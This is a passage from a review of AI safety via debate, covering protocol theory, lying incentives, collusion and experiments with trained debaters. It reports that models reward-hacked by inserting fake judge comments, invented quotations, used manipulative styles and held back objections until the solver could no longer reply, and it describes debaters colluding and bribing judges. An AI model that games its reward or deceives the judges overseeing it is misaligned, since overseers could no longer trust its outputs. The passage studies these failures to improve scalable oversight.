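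Bob's method is also the same whatever Alice does, so honesty is a dominant strategy, unlike in prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues expect debaters to learn such a strategy more easily. However, a single debate gives only a weak incentive to be honest, because with three levels an honest Alice wins every time but a liar may still win 63 times out of 64.

Since Bob only calculates and picks at random, the judge may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful, and show that one system is sometimes enough. In their setting, a system proves to a checker the result of a calculation that relies on many human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is right. If changing a small share of these judgments would not change the result, the checker can test a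 sample. When the result tolerates changes in 1% of the judgments, the sample is roughly a hundred, multiplied by some slowly growing factors.

Li and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues require the whole calculation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can break down her claims as the debate proceeds. They also point out that Chen and colleagues' condition treats all judgments alike. In the example with one essential sub-claim and 99 papers, a single change can reverse the conclusion, so that condition would require about a hundred checks, compared with about five using Bob's unequal weights.

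### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues prove that a checker in their setting needs ρᵈ questions, apart from a modest factor. They assume that the only way to learn what a human would say about a bottom claim is to ask, and that all the bottom claims are different. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step of the tree, a checker who wants to be right 99% of the time has to ask at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. For a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that minimum is 63, compared with the 293 in the table.

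The idea behind the proof is that however the checker spreads its questions over the tree, it will rarely ask about some critical set of bottom claims. Reversing the answers to only those claims would reverse the conclusion, but the checker would usually see no difference.

The 63 questions include the ones that an honest Bob asks for himself, so they are consistent with a judge who reads only 13 or 23 bits. With the lamp, reversing the count for either half of the switches reverses the answer, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, and ten splits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge looks at one switch, but Bob has to know all 1,024 to point to the wrong half. Similarly, Li and colleagues note that one human check would be enough for their trees if the debaters could work through all 970,299 bottom claims.

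A protocol could beat this bound only by using information about how the answers arise. Chen and colleagues need only one query when the answers follow a simple algebraic formula, and one can convert any database into that form. Doing the same for human judgment would amount to reading the code behind it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

### The price: true claims with fragile support

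Any limit on sensitivity excludes some true claims. With 99 papers and a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 to support her claim. If 65 support it, the claim is true by a wide margin, but the sensitivity is 65/16, or just over 4, so Bob's objection defeats her.

At 50 papers against 49, an honest Alice loses whichever answer she gives, so Bob's victory shows only that the question is too close to settle under these rules, not that the opposite of her answer is true. Losing either way also gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. If she says that 66 papers support the claim when only 50 do, she gets past the objection, and with one level Bob catches her in just 16 debates out of 66. Repeating the debate can still expose her, but an honest answer would have lost every time. Li and colleagues' guarantee for an honest Alice doesn't apply here, because it assumes that she has a stable argument.

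Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that one should distrust any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if one of them were wrong. A simple calculation supports this. If a judge read all 99 papers and had a 2% chance of misjudging each, the judge would get the majority wrong about 35% of the time when 50 papers supported the claim and 49 didn't, but practically never when 66 supported it. So in close cases, a limit of 4 prevents few verdicts that would otherwise have been reliable.

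This defence is weaker where people can check each step with near certainty. The machine with ten parts has a sensitivity of 10, so under a limit of 4 the true answer loses again, even though naming the broken part had seemed to solve the problem. A mathematical proof with 30 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 30. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and to use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

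Alice needs only one stable way of breaking down her claim, so she can also look for a different argument. She could skip the ten parts and say that the machine ran in at least 90 of its last 99 trials. This argument has a sensitivity of about 2.2 if a machine counts as working when most trials succeed. But the judge has to accept that rule, and someone has to have run the trials.

Depth also limits Bob's guaranteed chance, which is only about one in a million for an argument ten levels deep, even with a sensitivity of 4 at every step. This makes Kovařík's guess about truths that lie too far from the judge more precise. They are the truths for which every available explanation is either fragile or very deep. Barnes and Christiano suspect there are many. For example, long experience with similar cases can justify an expert's 90% confidence even when the expert has no argument that a layperson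 could check step by step.

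## False statements, biased judges and collusion

In feature debates and argument trees, the judge can check disputed facts, and the debaters want opposite things and argue equally well. In most of the examples, the judge also starts with accurate estimates. Real debates may lack one or more of these advantages, which changes the best strategy.

### When a lie doesn't pay

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, a debater doesn't gain by lying, because the opponent can expose the lie and the judge can check and penalise it. This requires that the opponent knows the statement is false and gains by saying so, and that the judge can reliably check that particular statement. The penalty must also be large enough, and there must be a right to reply to the last argument.

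How often the judge must catch lies to deter them depends on what a debater could get by being honest. Suppose a lie earns 1 if it works and −1 if the judge catches it, which happens with probability p. A lie then earns 1 − 2p on average, so a debater who expects v from honest argument does better by lying if p is below (1 − v)/2.

A debater who expects 0 from honesty gains by lying only if the judge catches fewer than half of all lies. But a debater assigned to the false answer might expect −0.6 from honesty, and would then gain by lying if the judge catches fewer than 80%. A debater who is certain to lose is no worse off if caught, so lying is worthwhile if there is any chance of escaping detection. Debaters are therefore more tempted to lie when their sides are assigned than when they choose freely.

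One check per debate can be enough even if the liar responds to an accusation by falsely accusing the opponent, as long as false accusations are penalized as heavily as lies. Checking the liar's statement exposes the lie, and checking the opponent's statement shows that it is true, which exposes the false accusation.

Without the right to reply to the last argument, Kovařík and Carey note, debaters could get away with much bolder claims.

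### When the judge can't check anything

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on communication assumes either verifiable disclosure, where informed parties can withhold facts but can't lie, or cheap talk, where they can lie as much as they like without a direct penalty. Feature debate is a disclosure model.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded the study of cheap talk with a model of one informed sender and one receiver who acts on the message. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

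For example, suppose a car needs some amount of repair between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. The customer wants exactly the right amount, and the mechanic always wants 0.1 more. If the customer believed exact figures, the mechanic would add 0.1 to each. But the mechanic can credibly say "a little" when the car needs less than 0.3 and "a lot" when it needs more. The customer then orders 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoint of the reported interval. At 0.3, the mechanic wants 0.4, which is equally far from both orders, so the mechanic has no reason to misreport above or below that point. If the mechanic wanted at least 0.25 more than the car needs, the mechanic couldn't credibly communicate even this much.

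Cheap talk games also always have a babbling equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. A sender who is ignored has no reason to be informative, so the receiver has no reason to start listening. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that a fully honest equilibrium exists if the sender and receiver want the same thing. If their interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling.

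In a debate, the two speakers are opposed to each other but not to the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models this situation for language models. Two debaters defend opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The judge has already seen each debater's initial answer and reasoning, and would be wrong with probability R₀ on that basis alone. The judge applies Bayes' rule perfectly, and there is a limit to how far any message can move the log-odds. Each debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, not on the messages it sends. The judge picks a rule for reaching verdicts, and the debaters then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge.

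Under these assumptions, the debate leaves the judge's probability of error at exactly R₀. The proof has two parts:

1. The judge can always ignore the debate, so the error need not be above R₀.
2. The verdict depends only on what the judge has seen and heard, so the debaters face the same game whether the true answer is yes or no. They can therefore play it in the same way in both cases. Their messages then contain no information about the answer, and no rule can bring the error below R₀.

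The limit on each message's influence plays no part in this proof.

Chen, Niu and colleagues stress that this is a worst case. When experiments find that debate helps judges, they attribute the result to other, more informative equilibria. But their model seems to rule those out too. Under any fixed rule for verdicts, the debaters are playing a zero-sum game, and all equilibria of such a game have the same value. Here the value is the probability that the judge says yes, and it doesn't depend on whether yes is the true answer, because the debaters play the same game either way. Suppose yes is 70% likely before the debate and the judge says yes with probability v. The judge is then right with probability 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v), which is never more than 70%.

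When competitive debate helps a judge, something outside this model must make true answers easier to defend than false ones. This might be quotations that the judge can look up, or the judge's ability to follow an argument and notice that a step fails.

Cheap talk can be useful if the judge can make even a single check. An opponent who names the broken part of a machine proves nothing by doing so, but the judge then knows where to look. Likewise, everything Alice says about halves of a row of switches is cheap talk until the judge looks at the last switch.

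### Arguments that the speaker doesn't believe

Another line of research, formal argumentation, represents a dispute as a graph of which arguments attack which. An argument stands if all its attackers fall, and it falls if at least one of them stands. An argument with no attackers therefore stands.

Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, built a debate game on such graphs. Players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. Each player starts with private knowledge and learns the opponent's arguments during play. They take turns defeating each other's latest argument, and a player who has no reply loses.

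Sakama (2013), in *Debate Games in Logic Programming*, gives the example of a criminal trial. Here it is, simplified so that each argument attacks only the one before it:

| | Argument | If everyone knows all six | If the defence doesn't know the sixth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Prosecution: the suspect had a motive and is guilty | Falls | Stands |
| 2 | Defence: there is no evidence | Stands | Falls |
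| 3 | Prosecution: a witness saw the suspect | Falls | Stands |
| 4 | Defence: it was too dark to see | Stands | Falls |
| 5 | Prosecution: it wasn't dark, because the victim's apartment has a light | Falls | Stands |
| 6 | The light was broken | Stands | – |

The prosecutor knows that the light was broken. An honest prosecutor has no reply to the fourth argument and loses, but a dishonest one wins by making the fifth argument and not mentioning the sixth.

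Players in this version of the game can't invent facts. There really was a light, and a light normally means that it isn't dark. A player is dishonest by using a rule while knowing that one of its exceptions applies. Sakama shows that if neither player's rules have exceptions, both players believe every claim they make.

Sakama also ranks dishonest claims by severity. The mildest useful kind has a conclusion that the speaker's own knowledge leaves open. The second kind has a conclusion that the speaker has no grounds for but that doesn't contradict the speaker's beliefs, and the third has a conclusion that contradicts them. Giving a bad reason for something one believes is pointless in this game, because an honest argument for the same conclusion is available. A player who has run out of honest replies should use the mildest claim that works. But a player who knows everything the opponent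 knows and more can win by being honest.

Winning here only means having the last argument that stands. Kovařík and Carey considered this literature less relevant to their question of how arguments relate to the world, because it takes the arguments and their structure as given.

### Catching a dishonest argument

To catch the prosecutor, the defence has to find out about the broken light or suspect that the prosecutor is hiding something. Takahashi and Yokohama's *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* models such suspicion by giving each player a prediction of what the other knows. If an argument is defeated according to the listener's prediction, the listener can challenge it, and the speaker must immediately give an excuse.

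In their example, a student wants a friend to apply to a professor's laboratory and says that the professor is generous. The friend dislikes strict professors, knows that this one is strict, and knows that the student knows it too. The friend therefore accuses the student of hiding this. The conversation can continue in different ways:

- The student honestly replies that the professor is strict but could help the friend's career. This clears up the suspicion.
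- The student claims that the professor isn't strict, having given a top grade for a mediocre report. The friend has heard that many students failed, and the student has no further excuse. The deception fails.
- The student adds that this is only a rumour and that the published results show everyone passed. The student's own knowledge contradicts this, but the friend can't tell, and the deception succeeds.

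The listener therefore has to know a lot about what the speaker knows. This method can also punish honest players, because a player who can't produce an excuse counts as dishonest whether or not they deceived anyone.

A lie can also be exposed because it conflicts with another of the liar's statements. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021) discuss an example in a survey called *Strategic Argumentation*, which has the same title as Dziuda's paper. Investigators find a suspect's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the suspect says that somebody stole it. The investigators then say that only the suspect was near the scene at the time. The suspect claims to have been at a facility that nobody can enter without an ID card. The judge can see that the two statements conflict without checking where the suspect was. But the contradiction appears only because the investigators' second accusation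 led the suspect to make another statement.

### Choosing what to say is hard

The suspect's mistake shows why players in such games can't say everything that seems to help them. In another example from Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, a player can prove a point in two ways. The short proof wins, but the long one includes an intermediate conclusion that the opponent can use to prove the opposite, so presenting both loses. With slightly different rules, the short proof fails on its own and the player has to present everything.

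A player with 30 private arguments has more than a billion sets of them to choose from. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) shows that no method can always find a winning move in polynomial time unless P = NP. This result applies even to a single move by a player who knows which arguments are public and doesn't try to predict the reply. A debater with the true answer may therefore lose because they can't find the right combination of arguments, even if nobody lies.

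Allowing only one argument per move would make the search easy, but *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) points out that a player may then be unable to respond even though she has the arguments to win. If two arguments attack her claim and she can answer each, she needs to give both answers at once to restore the claim.

### A judge with the wrong prior

Judges can go wrong in ways other than naive updating. Kovařík and Carey define a biased judge as one who updates correctly on each fact but starts from a prior that differs from the true distribution of worlds. The debaters' payoffs then depend on the judge's biased belief, so the debaters tailor their answers to it.

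Take the machine with ten parts again, but suppose each part works 98% of the time, independently of the others. All ten work in 82% of worlds, so this is the ordinary case. The judge believes that each part works only 85% of the time. The question is whether the machine runs, and the legal answers are yes and no. If all the parts work and both sides argue as before, the judge's final belief that the machine runs is:

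| N | Judge with the correct prior | Biased judge | Winner with the biased judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% | 44% | No |
| 6 | 92% | 52% | Yes |
| 8 | 96% | 72% | Yes |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | Yes |

With N = 5, the biased judge gives each of the five unseen parts an 85% chance of working, so it puts the chance that all five work at 0.85⁵, or 44%. "No" is therefore the only optimal answer when every part works, even though it is false. "No" also wins whenever a part is broken, because the opponent can show that part. The debate therefore always ends in "no", which is right in only 18% of worlds. With a correct prior, it would always have been right.

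The mistake about each part is small, but it compounds over the parts the judge hasn't seen. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying how far a judge can deviate from the ideal before the wrong side wins. Here the judge's estimate for each part can drop from 98% to just over 87% without changing the winner.

More time also helps the true answer win. One extra argument per debater is enough, and at N = 10 the prior no longer matters because the honest debater can show a full certificate.

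Kovařík and Carey also warn about tactics that a simple model of the judge wouldn't include. A debater might find a "bug" in the software that runs the debate or in the judge's psychology, or might use bribes and threats. A promise or threat can work even if the debater can't carry it out, as long as the judge believes it.

### When both debaters can profit from silence

Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that debate can't work without zero-sum payoffs, which give each debater a reason to expose flaws in the other's answers. The post starts from a powerful system that earns 1 if a person likes its answer and 0 otherwise, so it has a reason to hide any flaw in that answer. Debate adds a second system that can help the person spot these flaws, but various changes that look helpful might remove that system's reason to do so.

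One such change is to reward both debaters if both answers seem good. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Penalising both debaters when a debate is inconclusive could have a similar effect.

Suppose each debater's answer has a serious flaw that only the two of them know about. Each can expose the other's flaw or stay silent, and if neither flaw comes out, both receive a bonus b. The payoffs, with debater 1's first, are:

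| | Debater 2 exposes | Debater 2 stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debater 1 exposes | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Debater 1 stays silent | −1, 1 | b, b |

If the debaters choose at the same time, silence is stable only if the bonus b is at least 1. A smaller bonus does no harm, because each debater would rather win by exposing the other.

But suppose the debate continues until neither debater has anything to add. A debater who exposes the other's flaw can expect retaliation, which leaves both with 0 instead of the bonus b, so any bonus above zero is enough to keep both silent. With a fixed number of turns and a bonus below 1, the last speaker could expose the opponent without facing retaliation, and the opponent, expecting this, would speak up first. An unlimited right of reply therefore protects the judge against lies in the final argument but also makes it easier for debaters to hide each other's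 flaws.

Chen, Niu and colleagues recommend moving away from zero-sum payoffs. They propose a collaborative debate in which both debaters try to give the judge as much information about the true answer as possible. They prove that it does at least as well as competitive debate, but the comparison is lopsided because it uses the best equilibrium of the collaborative game and the worst equilibrium of the competitive one. More importantly, the collaborative game assumes that debaters want to inform the judge. In their current version, the language models are instructed to do so. That may be enough for models that follow the instructions, but Kovařík is concerned with systems that pursue whatever is rewarded. Rewarding such a system for information about the true answer would require knowing the answer.

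Payoffs can also stop being zero-sum because debaters have interests of their own. In the ID card example, Governatori, Maher and Olivieri imagine that the suspect bribes the investigators' representative to leave out the second accusation. The suspect then never mentions the facility, and the lie is not exposed. The clients' interests are still opposed, but their agents' interests no longer are. The survey considers audits as one defence, but checking whether an agent gave up while it still had a winning move is the same NP-complete problem that a player faces when looking for one.

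Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether the debaters argued fairly, but acknowledge that this might be even harder to judge than the original question.

### When one debater is stronger

Kovařík and Carey expect stronger debaters to win even from positions that favour their opponents, as happens in games such as Go. They also expect losing debaters to complicate the debate on purpose, since confusion makes the result less predictable. They suggest studying this by having two copies of the same debating program compete with different amounts of computing power.

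The lamp with 1,024 switches shows how large the effect can be. Alice makes a false claim about the lamp, and Bob has to pick the half of the row that she has got wrong, ten times in succession. If he picks the wrong half even once, Alice can win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate. If he picks wrongly 10% of the time, he gets all ten choices right in only 35% of debates, so the false claim wins the other 65%. A lamp with a million switches takes 20 rounds, and the false claim wins 64% of debates even if Bob picks wrongly only 5% of the time, so Alice has good reason to prefer complicated questions.

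Letting the debaters choose their answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the stronger debater always wins with the true answer against the false one, and wins 65% of the time with the false answer against the true one. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and debaters who give the same answer both get 0. The stronger debater's average payoffs are:

| | Weaker debater gives the true answer | Weaker debater gives the false answer |
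| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger debater gives the true answer | 0 | 1 |
| Stronger debater gives the false answer | 0.3 | 0 |

The stronger debater wants to disagree, because skill gives no advantage if both give the same answer. The weaker debater wants to agree for the same reason. In the only equilibrium, both choose randomly between the true and false answers, with the stronger one lying 77% of the time and the weaker one 23%. Debates end in the false answer 56% of the time, so a coin toss would be more accurate.

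Irving and colleagues propose training by self-play, in which a system debates against itself, so neither side is more skilled overall. If the debaters differ in skill, a judge can assign each one an answer, then repeat the debate with the answers swapped. With the numbers above, the stronger debater wins both debates 65% of the time, and the judge learns only who argues better. The other 35% of the time, the same answer wins both debates, and it is always the true one.

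## What trained debaters and real judges do

A debate experiment can produce wrong verdicts because the rules favour a false answer even under best play, or because the rules are sound but the players don't yet play well. More training might fix the second problem but won't fix the first, so an experiment is evidence about the theory only if we know roughly how well its players played.

### Digits and pixels

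The image experiment by Irving and colleagues comes closest to a feature debate. The debaters see a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, which the judge can't see. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel until the judge has seen four or six. The judge is a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels. It is a naive judge because it treats the pixels the debaters chose as if they were random.

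The debaters were untrained and chose each pixel by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations per move and running the judge's network at the end of each. The experiment therefore mostly tests what happens when both debaters play close to optimally.

One debater always argued for the true digit and the other lied, under one of two rules. A committed liar named a false digit at the start, and the judge's network compared only the two named digits. An uncommitted liar named no digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten was wrong.

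| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | First to move | Honest side wins against an uncommitted liar | Honest side wins against a committed liar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | Honest side | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 48.2% | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Honest side | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 59.4% | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

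The uncommitted liar does much better, even though the committed one uses the best of all nine possible lies. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the honest debater has two plans. After the first, the judge could still take the digit for a 9, and after the second, for a 7. A liar committed to 9 loses to the second plan, and a liar committed to 7 loses to the first. An uncommitted liar beats both by waiting to see which pixels are revealed. A committed liar needs one lie that works against every honest plan, while an uncommitted liar can use a different lie for each. Alice would have the same freedom in the holiday debate if the judge let her switch from Alaska to Hawaii.

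The uncommitted figures are also fairer to compare with the judge alone, because in both cases the judge has to pick one of ten digits. Holding the liar to one digit accounts for about half of the total gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four.

The lies that still succeed are mostly claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause is the rule that debaters may show only non-black pixels. An honest debater could prove that a digit isn't an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white, but the rule forbids it. Changing the rule might fix this problem, but making the honest debater stronger can't.

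Moving second helps in every row, as the theory of feature debate predicts. In 2019, Kovařík and collaborators repeated the experiment with search of varying depth. They found that moving second gave weak debaters a large advantage, most of which disappeared as the debaters got stronger, though they tested their strongest debaters on only 100 images. They conjecture that the last move is easier to plan. They also tried pictures of clothing, where the honest side won somewhat less often, probably because these pictures have many more non-black pixels to search through.

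Kovařík's group then used the game to train a classifier without showing it any true labels. The classifier guessed the digit in a full image, a six-pixel debate against an uncommitted opponent tested the guess, and the classifier learned from the guess only if it won. Training was stable, and the classifier's final accuracy was higher than the honest side's win rate in the debates, probably because errors cancelled out. If debates give the wrong result on a minority of the 4s, the classifier still learns what a 4 looks like from the majority. However, these debaters searched so little that choosing pixels at random would probably have worked about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a classifier can learn from unreliable feedback than that debate produces reliable feedback.

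### Hidden texts and visible problems

Most of the early language experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Carro and colleagues summarise the results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments*. Parrish and others (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate when they lacked access to the full text. Michael and others (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and others (2024) found that debates between strong language models helped weaker models judge, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training the debaters to win also made judges more accurate, as they report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge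 Accuracy*. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks without a hidden text, where debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

This pattern fits the theory, in which a feature is a true fact that a debater chooses to reveal. A quotation from a hidden text is much like a feature. If the judge can already see everything, a debater has no facts to reveal and can only say where to look.

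*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that earlier experiments compared debate with consultancy incorrectly, because judge accuracy is a suitable measure for simultaneous debate but not for consultancy. For example, if half the consultants argue for the true answer, a judge who believes all of them has the same 50% accuracy as one who tosses a coin.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when showing a judge where to look is enough. A strong model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. In the baseline, the judge hears only the solver's defence. The score averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised this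 score by 7 to 16 points. These judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly took the critic's objection on trust and summarised it. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because there were only five pairs and the two conditions were always present or absent together. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later write-up that adds mathematics problems, describes the dividing line as a threshold in the judge's ability.

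Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. In theory, rebuttals protect a correct solution from false objections, but these critics weren't trained to win, so they had little reason to invent any. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rebuttals would matter against trained critics.

### Judges who start out wrong

A judge with a wrong prior can still reach the truth in a feature debate if the honest side has time to show a full certificate, but real debates rarely offer one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) selects 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, and compares debate with consultancy for human judges with different prior beliefs. It also tests language models as judges, including on claims about the climate.

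Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment has a similar design, but each person judges only one debate. The questions concern ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the judges start with a false general belief about the topic.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 53 of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started unusually low. If many of its members were guessing, asking them again without a debate would also have moved their accuracy towards 50%.

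Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often. In a larger pool, 61% of all judgments were correct. Among the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. Votes that gave confident judges more weight were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards didn't help.

Language models were less consistent as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that ignores good arguments in this setup may just be following the instruction, so these results are weaker evidence about real prior beliefs than the human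 results.

In these experiments the debaters had no special access to the truth, and the judges could not check claims against evidence such as a pixel or a quotation. Where debate helped, it must have been because the judges could tell better arguments from worse ones.

### Style and conviction

Judges are also swayed by a debater's style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. One debater accused the culprit, the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style that was long-winded, full of jargon, built on fallacies or designed to set the judge's first impression. These styles moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether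 or not that side was right.

The data can't establish an effect for any of the four styles separately. The overall figure may also be higher than in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates whose manipulation had already swayed at least one of six language models. The result still contradicts feature debate's assumption that a judge's view depends only on the facts that have come out. Both sides can also use style, and a debater who only wants to win has good reason to do so.

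The judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is the opposite of a last-mover advantage and would fit the anchoring that Kovařík and Carey expected in realistic debates. But there were only four stories, each always debated in the same speaking order, so the two in which the true side spoke first may just have been easier.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side were less likely to choose it, doing so 48% of the time compared with 63% for everyone else. Those whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Neither comparison proves a cause, since better judges may both notice more and decide better.

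A debater's own beliefs also affect how persuasive it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro and colleagues used only the 145 of 300 contested questions on which all four models answered consistently. The models persuaded the judge more often when arguing for what they believed. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated those against the debater's belief as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

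Carro and colleagues take the first result as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It supports this if lying means arguing against one's own belief, but a model that is sincerely wrong would have the same advantage.

### Training a solver and a critic

Debate began as a training method, but of the language experiments described so far, only the one by Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained its debaters. The most thorough test of debate training is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns to produce whatever another AI system rewards. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

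One model plays both roles. As Alice, it solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. A weaker, fixed model judges eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The baseline has no Bob. The true answers are available for evaluating the results but are never used in training.

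Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The difference in peaks comes from a handful of training runs, and its reported certainty is too high because the analysis treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

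Someone without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so the stability matters more than the extra two points.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training had stabilized. A steady win rate doesn't show this, because Alice and Bob could be improving at the same pace. The researchers therefore had versions of each player compete against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob kept improving for about the first 25% of training and Alice for about the first 40%. After that, neither got clearly better, and there was no obvious rock-paper-scissors cycling. But the competing versions were never more than 5% of training apart, so the test could have missed a slow cycle. Players can also stop improving when better strategies exist but training fails to find them.

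Bob behaved as the theory predicts for a player who has to attack. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early on he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding earns no reward, and he quibbled over the wording of the problem if he had no better objection. The rewards also overrode Alice's instructions when the researchers told her to give wrong answers, and her accuracy recovered to a similar peak.

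The debates needed a word limit. In early tests without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, apparently because the judge mistook length for quality. More time to argue helps the honest side in a feature debate, because it can finish its proof, but here it helped whichever side was better at exploiting the judge. Better training wouldn't have fixed this, because Bob was already playing the game well.

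Replies mattered more when the judge was weaker. When the judge was limited to short answers without any hidden reasoning, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal brought her accuracy almost back to the level that debate reached with the normal judge, but in her rebuttals she resorted to bold type, capital letters and accusations of misconduct against Bob.

The critic did more damage in concurrent work by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues describe as a similar experiment with easier problems. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer answer. Kovařík and Carey identified this danger in leaving the last argument without a reply.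 The solver's accuracy still rose as the verdicts got worse, probably because the judge remained more likely to accept a good solution than a bad one. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants the solver's answers, but not to someone who relies on the verdicts.

The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then favouring those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, favouring the solutions the judge liked reduced accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic fixed this, but favouring the most damaging critiques had no measurable further benefit. In the training experiment, by contrast, a critic that never changed was no better than no critic.

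The difference in methods may explain the difference in results. Arcadia Alignment's method can only select from solutions the model already produces, and an ordinary critic can probably counter those. Reinforcement learning can gradually lead the solver to tricks it almost never tried at first, and a critic that isn't trained alongside the solver may be unable to counter them. Arcadia Alignment's tests also covered few problems, so they don't rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

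The judge may also have held Bob back. In a further test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but made only slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. A debater can therefore know the truth and still fail to convey it to the judge, which limits what debate can achieve even with a perfectly honest critic.

### A prover and an estimator that barely learned

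In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. Their results point to a more modest conclusion than their abstract, where they report that the players settled into degenerate strategies or uninformative equilibria. Such an outcome would be a serious problem for the protocol, because its purpose is to make honesty succeed in equilibrium.

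Each debate is about whether a given answer to a question about a QuALITY text is correct, and Bob has seen the text too. When the debate reaches a claim that is simple enough, a much stronger language model checks it several times in place of the human checker, and the majority verdict is used.

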